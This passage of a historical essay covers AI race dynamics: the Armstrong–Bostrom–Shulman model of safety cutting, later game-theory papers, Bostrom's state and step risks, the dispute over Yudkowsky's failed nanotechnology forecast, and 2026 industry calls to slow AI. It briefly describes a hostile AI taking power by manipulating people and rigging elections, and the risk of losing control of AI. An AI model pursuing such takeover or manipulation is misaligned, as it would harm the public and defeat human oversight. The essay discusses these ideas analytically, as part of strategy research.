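The risk of an accident also differs between AI and nuclear weapons. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their rough calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. History therefore offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a real risk to everyone. With AI, the winner would get most of the benefit, but the whole world would share the risk of disaster. Shulman and Armstrong expected the governments that were most optimistic or careless about the risk to pull ahead.

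Shulman and Armstrong concluded that countries had more to gain from an AI treaty than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to agree on one. Inspectors can look for uranium, but AI research is harder to detect because it needs only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated might also finish its intelligence explosion in secret and no longer care about sanctions. Drexler had raised nearly the same difficulty about assemblers in 1986. The point about computers is weaker now that the strongest systems need so many of them, which makes Hibbard's 2003 proposal to control powerful chips look better. Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that a country might use early AI systems, if they were safe, to enforce a slower pace afterwards.

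### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supplied the mathematical model of the race that Shulman and Armstrong had promised. In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

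Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them thinks about lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. However, it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the loss:

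*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because a team whose capability differs greatly from its rivals' gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team's capability is known to all. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of a disaster when µ = 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

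| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by the effect of teams knowing each other's capabilities. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so two teams that discover they are about equally capable will drop nearly all of theirs. Unexpectedly, adding teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

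The model gives a mechanism for two of Yudkowsky's earlier intuitions, that more leading projects mean more danger and that people would race less if the first AI served everybody, which amounts to lowering *e*. It also leaves out two things he considered essential. First, a team in the model can always make its AI completely safe by accepting a limited delay, whereas Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to make an AI safe at any speed. Second, the model includes no threats from outside the race. Speed was the precaution in *The Plan to Singularity* because Yudkowsky expected a war, whereas teams in the 2013 model hurry only because of their rivals, and hurrying only adds danger.

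### Whether fear of disaster slows anyone down

Later models changed some of these results. The result about knowledge matters to anyone who wants inspections, because inspectors reveal how far each side has got. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. If the outcome is less certain, openness helps on balance, because teams that find they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager published a later version of the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

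Researchers still disagree about whether the prospect of a catastrophe restrains the racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, however large the catastrophe. The disaster would hurt every player whoever caused it, so it makes no difference when a player compares moving first with being beaten. The case for haste that Yudkowsky put to den Otter in January 2000 had the same structure. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In their model, two firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold to a slower pace. The difference probably depends on whether a player can lower the total risk by slowing down. Restraint achieves nothing if the rival will launch the same dangerous system a month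 later, but it may help a lot if the rival would use that month to make its system safer.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that rivals will race regardless of what one does. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country that races partly creates the danger it is responding to. A rival's position also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a lagging country whose relations with the leader are only moderately hostile does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

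### AI first, but without the hurry

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology for the same reason as in 2002, but his view of haste had changed. He now distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from "step risks", which people run once, when they make a dangerous transition. An asteroid impact is a state risk, and the creation of a superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Waiting adds to state risks but gives people time to reduce step risks.

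According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, although in 2002 he had wanted to promote information technology as vigorously as possible. He allowed an exception for people who care only about those now alive. People alive now will die within a century or so unless somebody cures ageing, so they have more to gain from speed. He also warned that a race would reduce investment in safety, and recommended that projects collaborate.

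Yudkowsky eventually reversed the plan of 2000 altogether. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* considers whether dying people should want a superintelligence soon in case it can cure them. It answers that having their brains preserved offers better odds, since the dice for superhuman AI are "dramatically loaded against us".

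Nanotechnology stayed in the argument, but as something an AI would invent. A materials scientist complained about this in *For FAI*, posted on the website LessWrong in about 2013. *For FAI* argued that a hostile AI could take power by manipulating people and rigging elections, and that stories in which it builds nanobots from mail-order chemicals make scientists suspicious of the whole subject. The complaint is sound as advice on persuasion and also as logic, because a takeover by nanobots requires feasible nanotechnology as well as a superintelligence. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* listed nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms among the dangers that rapid AI-driven progress might bring. On that view, hurrying AI would bring nanotechnological weapons closer, and would help only if the AI also prevented their use.

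### The dispute over the failed forecast

In June 2022, Garfinkel used the failed nanotechnology forecast mainly as evidence about Yudkowsky's newer forecast that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had once been nearly as pessimistic about a different technology, had thought about it for years, and had founded an institute largely because of it. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time. He acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions, and said there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

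Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had been too young for the forecast to count. One compared the post to digging up somebody's old high-school essays, but then admitted to having confused the American and German school systems. The same reader thought that one passage Garfinkel quoted, in which Yudkowsky predicted nanotechnology by 2010, dated from 1996, when he was seventeen. That may be right, but the dated messages show that he kept the view. He was nineteen when he gave humanity a 30 per cent chance, and twenty when he published *The Plan to Singularity* and helped found the Institute. His youth is a reason to expect better judgement from him later, but he based his career on this belief, so it can't be dismissed as a passing remark.

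Others replied that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2003 and had published a series of essays on his mistakes. Garfinkel answered that the essays explain why Yudkowsky took so long to fear AI, but do not examine why he was wrong about nanotechnology. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* supports Garfinkel's point, since the mistake Yudkowsky admits there is his willingness to build an AI without knowing that it was safe. Garfinkel also found it unclear when Yudkowsky had stopped believing in the nanotechnology deadline. Yudkowsky still argued from the deadline in his published work in 2001 but not in 2006, which narrows the date a little. He seems to have dropped the deadline without ever saying publicly that it was wrong.

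One commenter replied more usefully by separating Yudkowsky's forecast of when nanotechnology would come from his claim about its danger. The forecast was plainly wrong, but nobody has tested his claim that widespread access to nanotechnology would be disastrous. The same commenter recalled that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky expected AI later than many others who worried about it, and that he predicted a later date than Shulman for computers mastering the board game Go. This counts against the idea that he always expects things too soon.

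The commenters then argued about how to treat a thinker with good ideas and bad probabilities. One thought that readers have to accept a mixed record to get original work, and that they should correct for his overconfidence and keep the rest. Another replied that the probabilities affect decisions, such as how to divide money between preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing an engineered plague. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone, preventing the plague saves humanity in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the same work loses less than half its value. Garfinkel later wrote, in reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

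His evidence is strongest against precise dates and extreme confidence, and it applies to more people than Yudkowsky, since the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Kurzweil and Voss all missed in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The comparison between the two technologies has also become less apt since 2022, because AI has become powerful while the assembler is still a proposal.

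*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the old forecast into a joke. It appeared between 19 November 2025, the date of an article it cites, and 16 January 2026, by which time a copy existed. The post quotes Yudkowsky's message of March 1999, then argues that if the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 a life, it concludes, donors should spend $3 quadrillion on rushing Friendly AI. The author offers to do the job for $1 million a year, preferably paid into a Swiss bank account.

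This is unfair to the 1999 argument, which was much more about war than grey goo and relied on a large probability of disaster, not a minute one. The figure of 10⁵² lives comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. But the joke does point to a weakness in both arguments, since the answer depends on a probability nobody has derived from anything. In the comments, the author wrote more seriously and compared people who grade their own forecasts with amateur investors who believe they beat the market and never check.

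### Links to the AI companies

Another commenter on the satire pretended to have thought that "Altman and the Amodeis" were already devoting their lives to saving everyone from grey goo. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Dario and Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. The early transhumanists do have links to the companies that now lead AI, but those links do not involve nanotechnology.

Shane Legg's 2008 comments show that he knew the argument about racing before he co-founded DeepMind, though in them he disagreed with Yudkowsky's plan. Altman gave more credit, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The compliment was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky was by then asking people to stop building general AI, but it is also a founder's own account of Yudkowsky's influence.

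Dario Amodei has the most direct connection with nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's notes list him as a scientific adviser and one of the three people who took part in the 2015 conversation with Drexler. In that conversation Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, said that nanofactories were probably more than ten years away. Nothing in the notes suggests that nanotechnology gave Amodei a reason to build AI.

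Ideas about racing also passed through institutions. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, Shulman worked on *Racing to the Precipice* while a research fellow at the renamed Singularity Institute. The acknowledgements in *Racing to the Precipice* include Anders Sandberg, who had designed diamond walls against Yudkowsky's goo in 1997. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas that Bostrom had met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist.

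It is harder to trace the argument that a careful group should lead because a careless one otherwise will. AI companies use it, as Drexler did in 1986 and Yudkowsky did in 1998. But people have said the same about many weapons, including the atomic bomb, so a company's founder could have reached it without reading either of them. The rival has also changed, since Yudkowsky first planned to build AI before nanotechnological weapons arrived, whereas the companies are trying to stay ahead of one another and of China. The companies do share with the early texts the idea of a race between safe and unsafe AI, which Yudkowsky described in 2001.

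### What the builders say about racing now

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control how fast AI research is automated. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposed a general pause but proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, and allowing the government to block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

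The waiting period resembles Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001, a pause that could last only as long as a team's lead allowed. A law would stop American companies from overtaking one another by skipping the wait. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended such agreements to keep teams from cutting their precautions step by step. But the law would not bind foreign companies. If a foreign rival were two months behind, a 90-day wait would give up the lead, so the letter's signatories had good reason to ask for an international effort.

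David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. The leading companies might well gain from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow, though a compulsory wait would also slow them down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.
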